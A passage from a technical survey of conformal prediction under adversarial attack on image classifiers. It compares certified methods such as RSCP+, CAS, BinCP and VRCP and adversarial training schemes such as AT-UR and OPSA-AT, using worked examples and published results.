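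Suppose the smoothed threshold is 0.80, σ is 0.25, and the smoothed scores of the cat picture are 0.30 for cat, 0.85 for dog, 0.90 for fox and 0.95 for rabbit. A budget of 0.125 raises the threshold by ε/σ = 0.5 standard deviations, from 0.84 to 1.34. The new threshold is 0.91 on the original scale, so the set grows from {cat} to {cat, dog, fox}. A budget of 0.5 raises the threshold by 2 standard deviations, to 0.998 on the original scale. The set then contains every label with an average probability above about 0.2%, including rabbit.

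The correction depends only on the ratio ε/σ, so more noise makes it smaller. But the classifier then works from noisier images, which makes its prediction sets larger.

### The sampling gap

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise, so RSCP estimates it from a few hundred noisy copies and treats the estimate as exact. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the proof therefore doesn't apply to the procedure people run.

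The threshold depends on all the calibration scores, so correcting for estimation error by bounding the error of each score requires every bound to hold at once. If each of 10,000 bounds holds independently with probability 0.999, the probability that they all hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Yan and colleagues avoid this with a method called RSCP+, which uses the estimate itself as the score. The noise is fresh for each picture, so the estimates for the calibration pictures and for a clean test picture are exchangeable, and the ordinary guarantee holds for them. Only the attacked test picture needs extra care. The proof goes from the clean estimate to the clean average, from there to the attacked average, and finally to the attacked estimate. The middle step costs ε/σ, as before. Each of the other two costs a margin b from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a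 sample average:

b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability that the margin is too small. A label enters the set if its estimated score Ŝ satisfies

Ŝ − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ )

and the operator calibrates for coverage of 1 − α + 2β to allow for the two possible failures.

The paper's experiments used N = 256 noisy copies and β = 0.001, so b is about 0.116. For the cat picture with ε/σ = 0.5, q + b is 0.916, the shift raises that to 0.970, and adding b again gives a limit of 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so the prediction set includes every label. At these settings, the same happens for any threshold above about 0.64. With 10,000 noisy copies, b is only 0.019 and the limit is 0.94, which again excludes rabbit.

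The experiments confirm this. With the plain THR or APS score, the repaired guarantee of RSCP+ was correct but useless without further changes, because the prediction sets contained all ten labels on CIFAR-10 and all 100 on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.125, and all 1,000 on ImageNet at 0.25.

### Making the sets smaller

Raising the threshold costs little if few scores lie just above it. Yan and colleagues propose a post-training transformation (PTT) that reshapes the base score to make this so:

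1. Set aside 500 labelled examples and compute their true labels' scores.
2. Replace each new score by its rank among those 500, divided by 500. The true labels' scores are now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Apply a steep sigmoid centred on 0.9, the target coverage.

With the paper's settings, a score at the 89th percentile becomes about 0.02 and one at the 91st becomes about 0.98. The transformation keeps the scores in order, so ordinary conformal prediction would return practically the same sets. It helps only when the operator smooths the scores and shifts the threshold. On CIFAR-10, without the sampling margins, the shift added 0.63 labels to the average set with the original THR score and 0.31 with the transformed one.

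With the margins included, PTT cut the average RSCP+ set from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.06 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, THR sets still contained all 1,000 labels. Replacing one of the two Hoeffding margins with an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the noisy copies agree, reduced the average to 59.12. (The other margin concerns the clean picture, which the operator never sees, so nobody can measure how well its copies agree.)

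The ImageNet average varied widely across 50 random splits, with a standard deviation of 136 labels, because the method occasionally still returned the full list. Using more noisy copies helps a great deal, and with 1,024 the average fell to 10.34. PTT is not guaranteed to make the sets smaller, and the paper includes an artificial one-dimensional example in which it makes them slightly larger.

The second proposal, robust conformal training (RCT), retrains the classifier's last layer. Each training batch supplies a small calibration set and some test pictures. The trainer runs RSCP on them, using smooth substitutes for the threshold and for set membership so that gradients exist. The loss penalises missing true labels and large sets. Under RSCP+ with PTT and THR scores, RCT reduced the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 26.06 to 18.30 but made no difference on CIFAR-10. With APS scores,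 it made the CIFAR-10 sets slightly larger.

Including the smoothing in training seems to matter. An earlier form of conformal training, designed to produce small ordinary sets, increased the average size of RSCP sets on CIFAR-10 from 2.11 labels to 3.50, while RCT reduced it to 1.93.

The noise level also needs tuning. At a fixed budget of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, RSCP+ with PTT produced sets averaging 3.34 labels at σ = 0.125, 2.15 at 0.25, 2.92 at 0.5 and 4.66 at 1. Larger budgets produce larger sets whatever the noise level. With σ set to twice the budget, the average rose from 2.15 labels at a budget of 0.125 to 3.27 at 0.25 and 5.56 at 0.5.

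### Using the whole distribution of scores

RSCP keeps only the average of the noisy scores, so its bound has to cover the case where every score is zero or one, although scores are usually less extreme. Suppose half the noisy copies of a picture give a label a score of 0.70 and half give it 0.90. The average is 0.80, and at ε/σ = 0.5 RSCP's upper bound on the average under attack is 0.91. But an attack can only change how often each score occurs. It can raise the share of copies scoring 0.90 from 50% to at most Φ(0.5), or 69%, so the average can't exceed 0.84.

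CAS, short for "CDF-aware sets" (Zargarbashi et al., 2024), divides the range of scores into bins, applies the Gaussian shift to the share of copies above each bin edge, and adds up the results to bound the average. It needs no more access to the network than RSCP does. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a citation network, its sets were smaller than RSCP's at every budget, by a factor of two or even three at large budgets.

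Those comparisons used 10,000 noisy copies per picture and, for both methods, no sampling correction. CAS has a correction of its own, which divides a small error allowance among the calibration pictures and the possible labels. Its cost is visible in a related CIFAR-10 test, in which the attacker may perturb every calibration picture and CAS has to lower its trust in all of them in much the same way. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, the correction raised the average set from 2.47 labels to 3.17. At 0.25, it raised it from 4.48 to 7.32, most of the full list. (CAS can also protect against corrupted calibration data.)

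### Analysing or restricting the network

A neural-network verifier bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of pictures, here everything within ε of a given one, without adding noise. It works through the network layer by layer, computing upper and lower limits on every intermediate value, and ends with limits on each label's probability and therefore on each THR score. In verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), Jeary and colleagues use such limits either at test time (VRCP-I) or at calibration (VRCP-C). There is no sampling error, and the budget can be in any norm the verifier supports, including ℓ∞, whereas the smoothing methods above are set up for ℓ2 when the input is a picture. VRCP-I also lets the operator choose a different budget for each picture without recalibrating.

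Exact limits take too long to compute except for small networks, and the faster verifiers in these experiments give valid but loose limits. Computing limits for one image took about 0.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds with a larger network on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.09 seconds for 1,024 noisy copies. On TinyImageNet, a faster verifier with looser limits took about 0.2 seconds.

Massena and colleagues build the limit into the network instead. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that constraints on the weights stop each output from changing by more than the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. They then use the score

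s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f_y(x) − b)/T )

where f_y is the label's logit, and b and T are constants (this b has nothing to do with the sampling margin). A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the score changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit of distance, and M = ε/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, for example, M is 0.05. A smaller T separates the labels more sharply but makes M larger.

After training, this method takes no more computation than ordinary conformal prediction, because each picture needs one pass through the network and M is a known constant. However, it restricts which networks the operator can use. Attention-based models, such as vision transformers, are not Lipschitz in general, and for most other networks the computable Lipschitz bounds are far too loose. The published version also handles only small ℓ2 budgets.

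### Yes-or-no scores and single samples

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), again uses noisy copies, but with a simpler measurement. Its method, BinCP, checks whether the label's score on each copy is at or below a cut-off τ. The label enters the set if the share of copies that pass is at least p. The operator can fix p and use the calibration set to find τ, or fix τ and find p.

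Suppose p and ε/σ are both 0.5. If a label gets at least 50% yes answers on the clean picture, no attack within the budget can bring its share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − 0.5), or about 31%. The operator therefore admits every label with at least 31% yes answers. This one calculation covers all pictures and labels, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for every calibration picture, at minimum.

A yes-or-no score also removes the weakness that CAS addressed, because the average of zeros and ones determines their whole distribution. The steep sigmoid in PTT pushes scores most of the way to 0 or 1, which may partly explain why it helps RSCP+ so much. Yes-or-no scores also have tighter sampling margins. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 noisy copies, while the sampling correction made CAS sets considerably larger when there were fewer than 2,000 copies. The base score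 no longer has to lie between 0 and 1, and one form of smoothing for ℓ1 budgets needs no sampling correction.

RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced later in 2025, uses a single noisy copy. The operator adds noise once to each calibration picture and once to each test picture, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. The proof bounds the coverage probability and leaves the individual scores alone. If a clean picture's set contains the true label with probability c over the random noise, then under attack the probability is at least

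Φ( Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ )

This function of c is convex, so its average over pictures is at least its value at the average c. The operator can therefore use average coverage in the formula. To keep 90% coverage after a shift of 0.5, the operator calibrates for 96.3%.

The required target rises steeply with the budget. At ε/σ = 2 it is 99.95%, and a finite threshold at that level requires more than 1,900 calibration pictures. At moderate budgets, Zargarbashi and colleagues find that RCP1's sets are about as large as those BinCP produces with 70 to 110 copies. They recommend RCP1 when computing time is limited, because the time saved can go towards a bigger and more accurate network. They do not claim that it beats methods with unlimited samples.

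The guarantee would not hold against an attacker who could submit the same picture repeatedly and keep whichever answer suited them best, even with fresh noise each time.

### How much larger are the sets?

Set sizes from different papers are rarely comparable, because the networks, budgets and numbers of noisy copies differ. The table groups results that share a network or at least a dataset and a budget. Jeary and colleagues ran the CIFAR tests and measured coverage under PGD. Yan and colleagues ran the ImageNet tests at a budget of 0.25, and Massena and colleagues ran those at 0.02. All the tests had a coverage target of 90%.

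| Data, norm and budget | Method | Coverage | Set size | Network runs per test picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | Ordinary | 87.8% | 1.72 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | RSCP+ | 100% | 10 | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3% | 8.36 | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | VRCP-I | 98.6% | 4.45 | 1, plus the verifier |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.03 | VRCP-C | 99.5% | 5.02 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.02 | Ordinary | 89.0% | 6.70 | 1 |
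| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.02 | RSCP+ with PTT | 92.5% | 26.38 | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.02 | VRCP-I | 97.1% | 22.53 | 1, plus the verifier |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.02 | VRCP-C | 98.3% | 23.68 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.001 | Ordinary | 87.2% | 1.74 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.001 | VRCP-I | 94.7% | 2.26 | 1, plus the verifier |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.001 | VRCP-C | 93.1% | 2.34 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.25 | RSCP+ | 100% | 1,000 | 256 |
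| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.25 | RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein | At least 90%, by proof | 59.12 | 256 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.25 | RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein | At least 90%, by proof | 10.34 | 1,024 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.02 | CAS | 100% | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.02 | 1-Lipschitz network | 97.4% | 111.0 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, certifying against a budget of 0.03 added nearly three labels per picture to prevent a loss of about two points of coverage under PGD. That is a large increase for protection against a very small perturbation, which would change each pixel value by about a seventh of a colour step if spread evenly. Some of the increase was unnecessary. With exact bounds and an ideal attack, VRCP-C's coverage would be close to 90%. It was 99.5% under PGD, which suggests that the verifier's bounds were loose, although PGD may also have missed stronger perturbations.

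VRCP beat the smoothing methods in this comparison, but the networks used gave it an advantage. Jeary and colleagues needed networks small enough for a verifier to handle, and they apparently didn't train them on noisy images, although users of smoothing normally do. With a deeper, noise-trained network, Yan and colleagues used RSCP+ with PTT to get prediction sets averaging 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10, at four times the perturbation budget and with a quarter of the noisy copies. The choice of network evidently matters at least as much as the choice of certificate.

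The ImageNet comparison has a similar problem. CAS returned the full list of labels with 1,024 noisy copies, a tenth of the number its designers used, so the test mainly shows that CAS needs a lot of computation. It took 7.92 seconds per picture, compared with 0.012 for the 1-Lipschitz network. The paper has no ImageNet result for RSCP+ with PTT. With the same 1,024 copies, that method's published average is 10.34 labels, less than a tenth of the Lipschitz network's 111. Its guarantee also covers perturbations more than 12 times as large, if both papers use the same pixel scale. On these figures, smoothing gives much better sets on ImageNet when a system can run the network a thousand times per picture, and the Lipschitz network suits a system that can run it only once.

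### Keeping the small sets and certifying the loss

An operator who finds certified sets too large can keep the threshold unchanged and use the audit by Massena and colleagues, described earlier, to calculate a lower limit on coverage under attack. The same bounds also give an upper limit. With M = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.80, the upper limit is the share of audit pictures whose true label scored at most 0.85 before any attack. Apart from sampling error, coverage under any attack lies between these two limits.

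The margin for that error is fairly small. The paper allows a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for all budgets together. If 88% of 5,000 audit pictures are safe at some budget, the formula gives a floor of about 85%. With 35,000 pictures, the number used for ImageNet, the floor would be about 87%.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, the audit takes very little computing time and leaves the prediction sets as small as before. Whether the guaranteed coverage is high enough depends on the use. A hospital might accept 85% guaranteed coverage on attacked scans if the alternative is to send most scans to a doctor.

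### Does certified coverage limit an inflation attack?

Returning every label satisfies the coverage guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much an attacker can inflate the sets. Certification causes some of the same harm even without an attacker. At a budget of 0.125, the set for the clean cat picture grew from {cat} to {cat, dog, fox}. A hospital that accepts only single-label sets would send a case with three labels to a doctor.

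The bounds behind the guarantee do limit inflation, however, because they work in both directions. If an attack can't raise a score by more than M, it can't lower one by more than M either. A wrong label can therefore enter an attacked picture's ordinary set only if its clean score is at most q + M, which means it is already in the clean picture's certified set. Jeary and colleagues prove that a picture's VRCP-I set likewise contains every ordinary set that any picture within the budget could produce. For the cat picture, an attacker facing the ordinary threshold on smoothed scores could add dog and fox but never rabbit.

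Certified sets use a threshold of q + M, and an attacker can lower scores by another M, so a label can enter the set if its clean score is at most q + 2M. In the example, that limit is 0.967, so rabbit can enter too. Before deployment, an operator can apply a threshold of q + 2M to clean held-out pictures and count the labels in each set. Up to sampling error, the average count is an upper bound on the average size of certified sets under any attack within the budget. It would be useful to publish this figure next to certified coverage.

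At test time the operator has only the received picture, but can still partly check what the clean one would have given. Any label that scores at most q − M on the received picture must have been in the clean picture's ordinary set, since the attack can't have lowered its score by more than M. If several labels pass this stricter test, the classifier would have been unsure even without an attack. If only one passes and the certified set has eight, an attack might have made the set larger, or the bound might be loose. Massena and colleagues use this stricter set for a different purpose, to calculate the floor in their audit.

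The cap on the size of THR sets holds at test time for every picture and every perturbation. It still applies after smoothing, because averaged probabilities add up to 1, but the threshold correction changes it to 1/(1 − q′), which grows quickly with the budget. In the example, the cap rises from five labels to 11 for a budget of 0.125, already more than the 10 labels in CIFAR-10, and to about 445 for a budget of 0.5. PTT and the sigmoid score of the Lipschitz networks have no such cap.

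Capping the prediction set at, say, five labels would break the guarantee, because the proof relies on returning every label below the corrected threshold. An attacker could then push the true label into sixth place. Keeping the sets small without losing the guarantee requires a classifier that still separates the true label from the others after an attack.

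## Do adversarially trained classifiers keep prediction sets small under attack?

Calibrating on attacked pictures restores coverage for any classifier, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling labels apart. If an attack pushes the true label to the bottom of the ranking, only a nearly full set will contain it. Liu and colleagues saw this in the classifiers they tested without adversarial training, whose sets included almost every label. Keeping sets small requires a classifier that still ranks the true label near the top when a picture is attacked, and adversarial training is the main way to get one.

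### What adversarial training gains and costs

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on images perturbed by ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Under PGD100 with the same budget, the prediction sets contained 17% to 31% of the labels on average, depending on the dataset. Sets built from random scores would have to contain 90% of the labels to reach the coverage target.

Adversarial training enlarged the prediction sets even when there was no attack. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.62 labels on CIFAR-10 and 6.19 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.03 and 2.39 without adversarial training.

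*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* reports much bigger gains for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. With calibration and test attacks at 8/255, the average set fell from 70.5 labels without adversarial training to 17.1 with training at 4/255 and 4.90 with training at 8/255. On MNIST, training at 8/255 cut the average from 2.84 labels to 0.90, so some sets were empty. But Qian and Xing used FGSM throughout, and the CIFAR-100 classifier trained at 8/255 may have learned to infer the label from the perturbations, as some of their CIFAR-10 classifiers probably did. Its coverage was 89.7% under the 8/255 attack but only 84.7% under a much weaker one at 2/255. When Bao and colleagues attacked an FGSM-trained network with PGD on CIFAR-100, its prediction sets contained about 65 labels. The architectures differ, but a set size of 4.90 under FGSM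 is poor evidence of the set size under PGD.

### Do TRADES and MART enlarge the sets?

TRADES and MART are refinements of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the predictions for a clean picture and its perturbed version differ. MART uses a similar penalty but gives it more weight on pictures that are hard to classify. Both are designed to get the top label right more often under attack.

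Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training methods often enlarge prediction sets even though they improve accuracy under attack. The table gives their average set sizes.

| Dataset | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, AutoAttack | Standard, PGD100 | TRADES, PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.29 | 12.22 | 15.26 | 23.79 | 27.60 |
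| Caltech-256 | 23.73 | 22.82 | 28.89 | 43.20 | 44.80 |
| CUB-200 | 17.75 | 22.29 | 25.01 | 37.37 | 52.18 |

Under AutoAttack, MART enlarged the prediction sets on all four datasets, as claimed, but part of the increase came from its slightly higher coverage on each. TRADES enlarged the sets only on CUB-200 (pictures of birds), where it also lowered accuracy under attack from 23.34% to 22.30%. On the other three datasets, it gave smaller sets and better accuracy, contrary to the claim.

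The PGD100 results fit the claim better. TRADES has larger sets on every dataset, although the gap on Caltech-256 is smaller than the spread between trials. The entropy attack on CIFAR-100 gave the same order, with 27.67 labels for TRADES against 23.82. TRADES also has larger sets on clean CIFAR-100 images (8.17 labels against 6.19), but its coverage there is 1.5 points lower, so higher coverage can't explain the larger sets.

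AutoAttack probably makes TRADES look better than it is, because its default output leaves many images unperturbed. On CIFAR-100, it would leave 63% of images unperturbed for TRADES and 56% for standard adversarial training, since TRADES misclassifies more clean images.

In CIFAR-10 tests by Bao and colleagues, TRADES gave smaller prediction sets than standard PGD training, even under PGD attack. However, their PGD-trained classifier misclassified more than half of the clean images, so TRADES was being compared with a badly trained model. An operator can infer little about set size from the training method without also knowing the classifier's clean accuracy.

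A more accurate classifier can need larger prediction sets, because accuracy measures only how often the true label is ranked first. For example, one classifier might rank the true label first on 50 of 100 attacked pictures, second on 40 and last on 10. It needs two labels per set to cover 90 pictures. Another might rank the true label first on 55, tenth on 35 and last on 10. It is more accurate but needs ten labels per set to cover 90 pictures.

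### AT-UR: penalising spread and weighting by rank

Liu and colleagues designed uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR) to rank the true label higher even when it can't come first. It makes two changes to the training loss, which can be used separately or together.

The first change is an entropy penalty. For each attacked training picture, the loss becomes

−log p_y + λH(p)

where p_y is the true label's probability, H(p) is the entropy of all the probabilities, and λ is 0.3. The researchers chose that value from four candidates tested on CIFAR-100. The penalty makes it costly to spread probability over many labels.

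The second change multiplies each picture's loss by a weight that depends on the true label's rank:

w = 1 + Beta(r; 1.1, b)

Here r is the true label's rank, rescaled from 0 (first place) to almost 1 (last place), and Beta is the density of the Beta distribution. With b = 5 and 100 classes, a picture gets a weight of 1 if its true label is in first place, 4.8 in second, 4.9 in third, 3.3 in twentieth and 1.4 in fiftieth. Training therefore concentrates on pictures whose true label ranks just below first place. Pictures that the classifier already gets right need less attention, and those whose true label ranks near the bottom may be too hard to learn. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet50 classified only about 45% of its attacked training pictures correctly after 60 passes through the data, so it can't fit them all.

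A control experiment supports the focus on near misses. Using a weight that keeps rising with rank, as in focal loss, increased the size of the sets under PGD100 from 23.79 to 27.24 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 43.20 to 48.35 on Caltech-256. MART's extra weight on hard pictures may enlarge its sets for a similar reason. The exact shape of the weight curve matters less, since every value of b from 2 to 6 gave between 35 and 39 labels on Caltech-256.

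### Does the theorem explain the gain?

The paper includes a theorem that the expected set size is at most

Σ_k σ_k E[loss | the true label has rank k]

where σ_k is proportional to the Beta density at k/(K + 1) and K is the number of classes. The proof first bounds the expected set size by the true label's average rank, counting ranks only up to a cut-off. It then bounds that average by the weighted loss.

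The first step can fail. Suppose a classifier always gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which match how often each is true. The true label's average rank is 1.4, but at 90% coverage every non-randomized APS set contains both labels. The final bound still holds, because σ_k includes constants that depend on the classifier and can be large. With the smallest constants the proof allows, the bound is about 27 labels, though only two exist. Training can also change those constants, so lowering the weighted loss doesn't necessarily shrink the sets. The theorem doesn't cover the entropy penalty either, and the evidence for AT-UR comes from its experiments.

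### How much does AT-UR help?

The CIFAR-100 results below all start from standard adversarial training. The first four columns are average set sizes, and the last is top-label accuracy under PGD100.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD100 | Entropy attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.19 | 14.29 | 23.79 | 23.82 | 28.49% |
| With entropy penalty | 6.21 | 13.29 | 22.05 | 21.79 | 28.33% |
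| With Beta weighting | 5.21 | 11.61 | 22.64 | 22.85 | 28.04% |
| With both | 5.34 | 11.78 | 22.53 | 22.55 | 27.20% |

Beta weighting reduces the average prediction set size by 19% under AutoAttack, from 14.29 labels to 11.61, but by only about 5% under PGD100 and 4% under the entropy attack. The last two reductions are each about one label, which is roughly the spread between trials. The reduction on clean images is 16%, so if AutoAttack left more than half of the images unperturbed, much of the reduction under AutoAttack may come from those images.

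Some of the gain under AutoAttack also comes from lower coverage. The researchers applied the three versions of AT-UR to three kinds of adversarial training on four datasets, for 36 comparisons with a baseline. The average set was smaller in 33 comparisons and coverage was lower in 33, though not exactly the same 33. Most baselines covered well over the 90% target, so AT-UR made sets smaller partly by reducing excess coverage. In the researchers' plots of set size at equal coverage, made under PGD100, AT-UR still gives smaller sets in most cases.

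The benefit varies a lot by dataset. Under PGD100, Beta weighting reduced the Caltech-256 sets from 43.20 labels to 35.39, while no version made a noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. Beta weighting alone appears to lose its advantage on Caltech-256 at larger attack budgets. Its sets were slightly larger than the baseline's at 12/255 (79.79 labels against 78.80) and at 16/255 (142.17 against 136.86), though both gaps are within the spread between trials. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that AT-UR is consistently better than the baseline across budgets on this dataset.

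AT-UR usually lowers top-label accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under PGD100, using both of its changes lowered accuracy from 50.17% to 46.69%. Adding the entropy penalty to TRADES caused the largest losses. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 69.57% to 57.17%, though the sets under PGD100 shrank from 44.80 labels to 38.83.

Top-label accuracy matters to a hospital that accepts single-label sets automatically, because the one label in such a set is the classifier's top label. The hospital cannot determine from average set size or overall coverage how often those labels are wrong. The paper, however, treats top-label accuracy as irrelevant once a system returns sets.

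### OPSA-AT: calibrating inside each training batch

AT-UR doesn't use a conformal threshold during training. OPSA-AT, the defence that Bao and colleagues built around their OPSA attack, computes one for every batch, as robust conformal training does, but trains against actual attacked pictures. Each update has four steps:

1. Split the batch at random into a training part and a calibration part.
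2. Perturb the pictures in the training part with OPSA.
3. Compute the threshold τ on the true labels' logits in the calibration part, so that about 90% of them are at or above it.
4. Adjust the network to keep true labels above τ and wrong labels below it on the perturbed pictures.

In the published algorithm the calibration part stays clean, so training resembles clean calibration. The experiments then use attacked calibration.

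OPSA-AT uses the exact quantile as its threshold, whereas earlier conformal training used a smooth substitute. On CIFAR-10, the exact quantile gave slightly smaller sets than the substitute, with 3.11 labels against 3.37 under the OPSA attack and 1.24 against 1.30 on clean images.

An exact quantile from a small batch is still noisy. The CIFAR-10 batches had 64 images. If half go to calibration, τ is the 30th largest of 32 logits, and the resulting coverage varies by about five percentage points from batch to batch. For CIFAR-100, Bao and colleagues recommend 500 to 1,000 images but had memory for only 200.

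### A sign error in the loss

The loss has a classification term and a size term. Write u for the true label's soft membership of the set, a number between 0 and 1 that OPSA's sigmoid supplies, and v for the sum of the wrong labels' memberships. The classification term is u − v and the size term is u + v. The text says to maximize the classification term, which makes sense, because u should be high and v low. But the printed formula adds it to a total that training minimizes:

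(u − v) + λ(u + v) = (1 + λ)u − (1 − λ)v

Minimizing this pushes the true label out of the set. If λ is below 1, it also pulls wrong labels in. With the sign of the classification term reversed, the total becomes

−(u − v) + λ(u + v) = −(1 − λ)u + (1 + λ)v

which rewards keeping the true label and removing the others, provided λ is below 1. Above 1, the size term wins and the true label is better left out. The trained classifiers work well, so the experiments presumably used the corrected sign.

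### OPSA-AT against TRADES

The table compares OPSA-AT's average set sizes with those of TRADES, the closest competing method overall. APGD is the first component of AutoAttack, and Square is its random-search component.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT | CIFAR-100, TRADES | CIFAR-100, OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | 1.24 | 8.81 | 8.41 |
| FGSM | 3.59 | 2.50 | 28.27 | 24.52 |
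| PGD, 40 steps | 3.97 | 3.24 | 32.04 | 33.74 |
| Square | 2.16 | 1.90 | 11.61 | 13.81 |
| APGD | 2.64 | 2.32 | 13.54 | 16.01 |
| AutoAttack | 2.66 | 2.36 | 13.70 | 13.42 |
| OPSA | 4.02 | 3.11 | 32.30 | 32.07 |

On CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT had the smallest prediction sets of all the defences, both on clean images and under each of the eight attacks tested. Its sets were 23% smaller than those of TRADES under OPSA, the attack OPSA-AT was trained on, and 18% smaller under 40-step PGD.

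The CIFAR-100 results are mixed, although Bao and colleagues describe them as confirming OPSA-AT's superiority. TRADES produces smaller sets than OPSA-AT under PGD, Square and APGD. OPSA-AT's sets are about a quarter of a label smaller under AutoAttack and OPSA, but its coverage is also lower, by 0.7 and 1.2 points respectively. At equal coverage, TRADES might well have the smaller sets under these two attacks too.

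The AutoAttack figure for OPSA-AT is also odd. AutoAttack and APGD give almost the same set size for TRADES, MART and standard PGD training, but on CIFAR-100, OPSA-AT averages 16.01 labels under APGD and 13.42 under AutoAttack. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and only the lower figure puts OPSA-AT ahead of TRADES.

The small batches may be part of the problem, as Bao and colleagues suggest. With 100 classes, a calibration split of about 100 images contains roughly one example per class.

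### Does raising or lowering entropy shrink the sets?

The two explanations for smaller sets contradict each other. AT-UR penalises entropy on the premise that a classifier whose probabilities are less spread out needs smaller sets, but Qian and Xing conclude that adversarial training reduces set size "through increased output entropy".

Their own theorem points the other way. It treats the true label's probability p as fixed and assumes that the wrong labels share the remaining 1 − p at random. A wrong label enters the set if it gets at least 1 − q, where q is the THR threshold. With K classes,

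expected set size ≤ coverage + (K − 1) · (1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p))^(K − 2)

Adversarial training should raise p on attacked pictures and lower q, and both changes increase the ratio (1 − q)/(1 − p) and so reduce the bound. (The paper prints the inequality between the two ratios backwards and also calls the bound increasing in the ratio. The two slips cancel out.)

With ten classes and 90% coverage, the bound is 7.2 labels when p is 0.3 and q is 0.97. If adversarial training raises p to 0.6 and lowers q to 0.92, the bound falls to 2.4. If the wrong labels split the remaining probability equally, the entropy also falls, from 2.15 to 1.55. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that higher entropy shrinks the sets.

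Adversarial training does raise entropy on clean pictures, at least in theory. Ledda and colleagues prove this for two classes. If a picture truly belongs to class A with probability z, standard training with unlimited data leads the classifier to report z. Suppose an attacker can move the reported probability by β in either direction. Adversarial training then leads to a report of

z − β(2z − 1)

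which is closer to one half. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the classifier reports 0.74 for the clean picture. An attack can lower this to 0.54, so class A stays on top. A standard classifier would report 0.90 for the clean picture, but its training does nothing to limit how far an attack could move that number. The higher entropy is a by-product of training for resistance, and the resistance is what keeps the sets small. Ledda and colleagues didn't measure prediction sets.

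Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small prediction set. Suppose an attack makes an undefended classifier give the cat picture probabilities of 0.01 for cat, 0.97 for dog, 0.01 for fox and 0.01 for rabbit. The entropy is low because the classifier is almost certain of a wrong answer. If the attack also lowers the true label's probability to 0.01 on more than a tenth of the calibration pictures, the threshold will admit every label with a probability of at least 0.01, so this picture's set contains all four labels. Under the same attack, an adversarially trained classifier might give 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Its entropy is much higher, but if its threshold admits only labels with a probability of at least 0.40, the set is {cat}.

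When adversarial training replaces standard training, entropy can rise while the sets shrink. AT-UR's premise that higher entropy goes with larger sets applies more narrowly, to classifiers that all had adversarial training and rank the true label about equally well. The evidence mostly supports it for those classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that TRADES and MART had higher entropy on attacked images than standard adversarial training, and often larger sets. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to keep some probability on every label, also raises entropy. It increased the average Caltech-256 set from 43.20 labels to 46.39, with coverage about one point lower.

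Even in that comparison, entropy itself may not be the cause. Before calibrating, the researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen to make the classifier's confidence match its accuracy. If the entropy penalty only sharpened every prediction by the same factor, this scaling would undo it. Any remaining gain has to come from a change that dividing by one number can't reverse, such as moving probability off labels that are almost never right.

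The penalty can also reduce accuracy and enlarge the prediction sets. When the classifier doesn't rank the true label near the top, sharper probabilities lower that label's probability, and its worse score can raise the threshold for every picture. Adding the penalty to TRADES on CIFAR-100 reduced clean accuracy from 62.83% to 57.03% and enlarged the clean sets from 8.17 labels to 10.04. Under AutoAttack, it barely changed the set size (12.39 labels against 12.22). With Fair-AT, a variant that gives more weight to classes with many errors, the penalty raised the average set size from 13.60 labels to 14.43, but the spread between trials was more than two labels.

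A direct test of whether entropy itself affects set size would compare, at equal coverage, classifiers that differ in entropy but have the same distribution of true-label ranks under attack. If their sets were the same size, trainers could drop the entropy penalty and optimize only the ranks.

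## How much corrupted data does it take to move the threshold?

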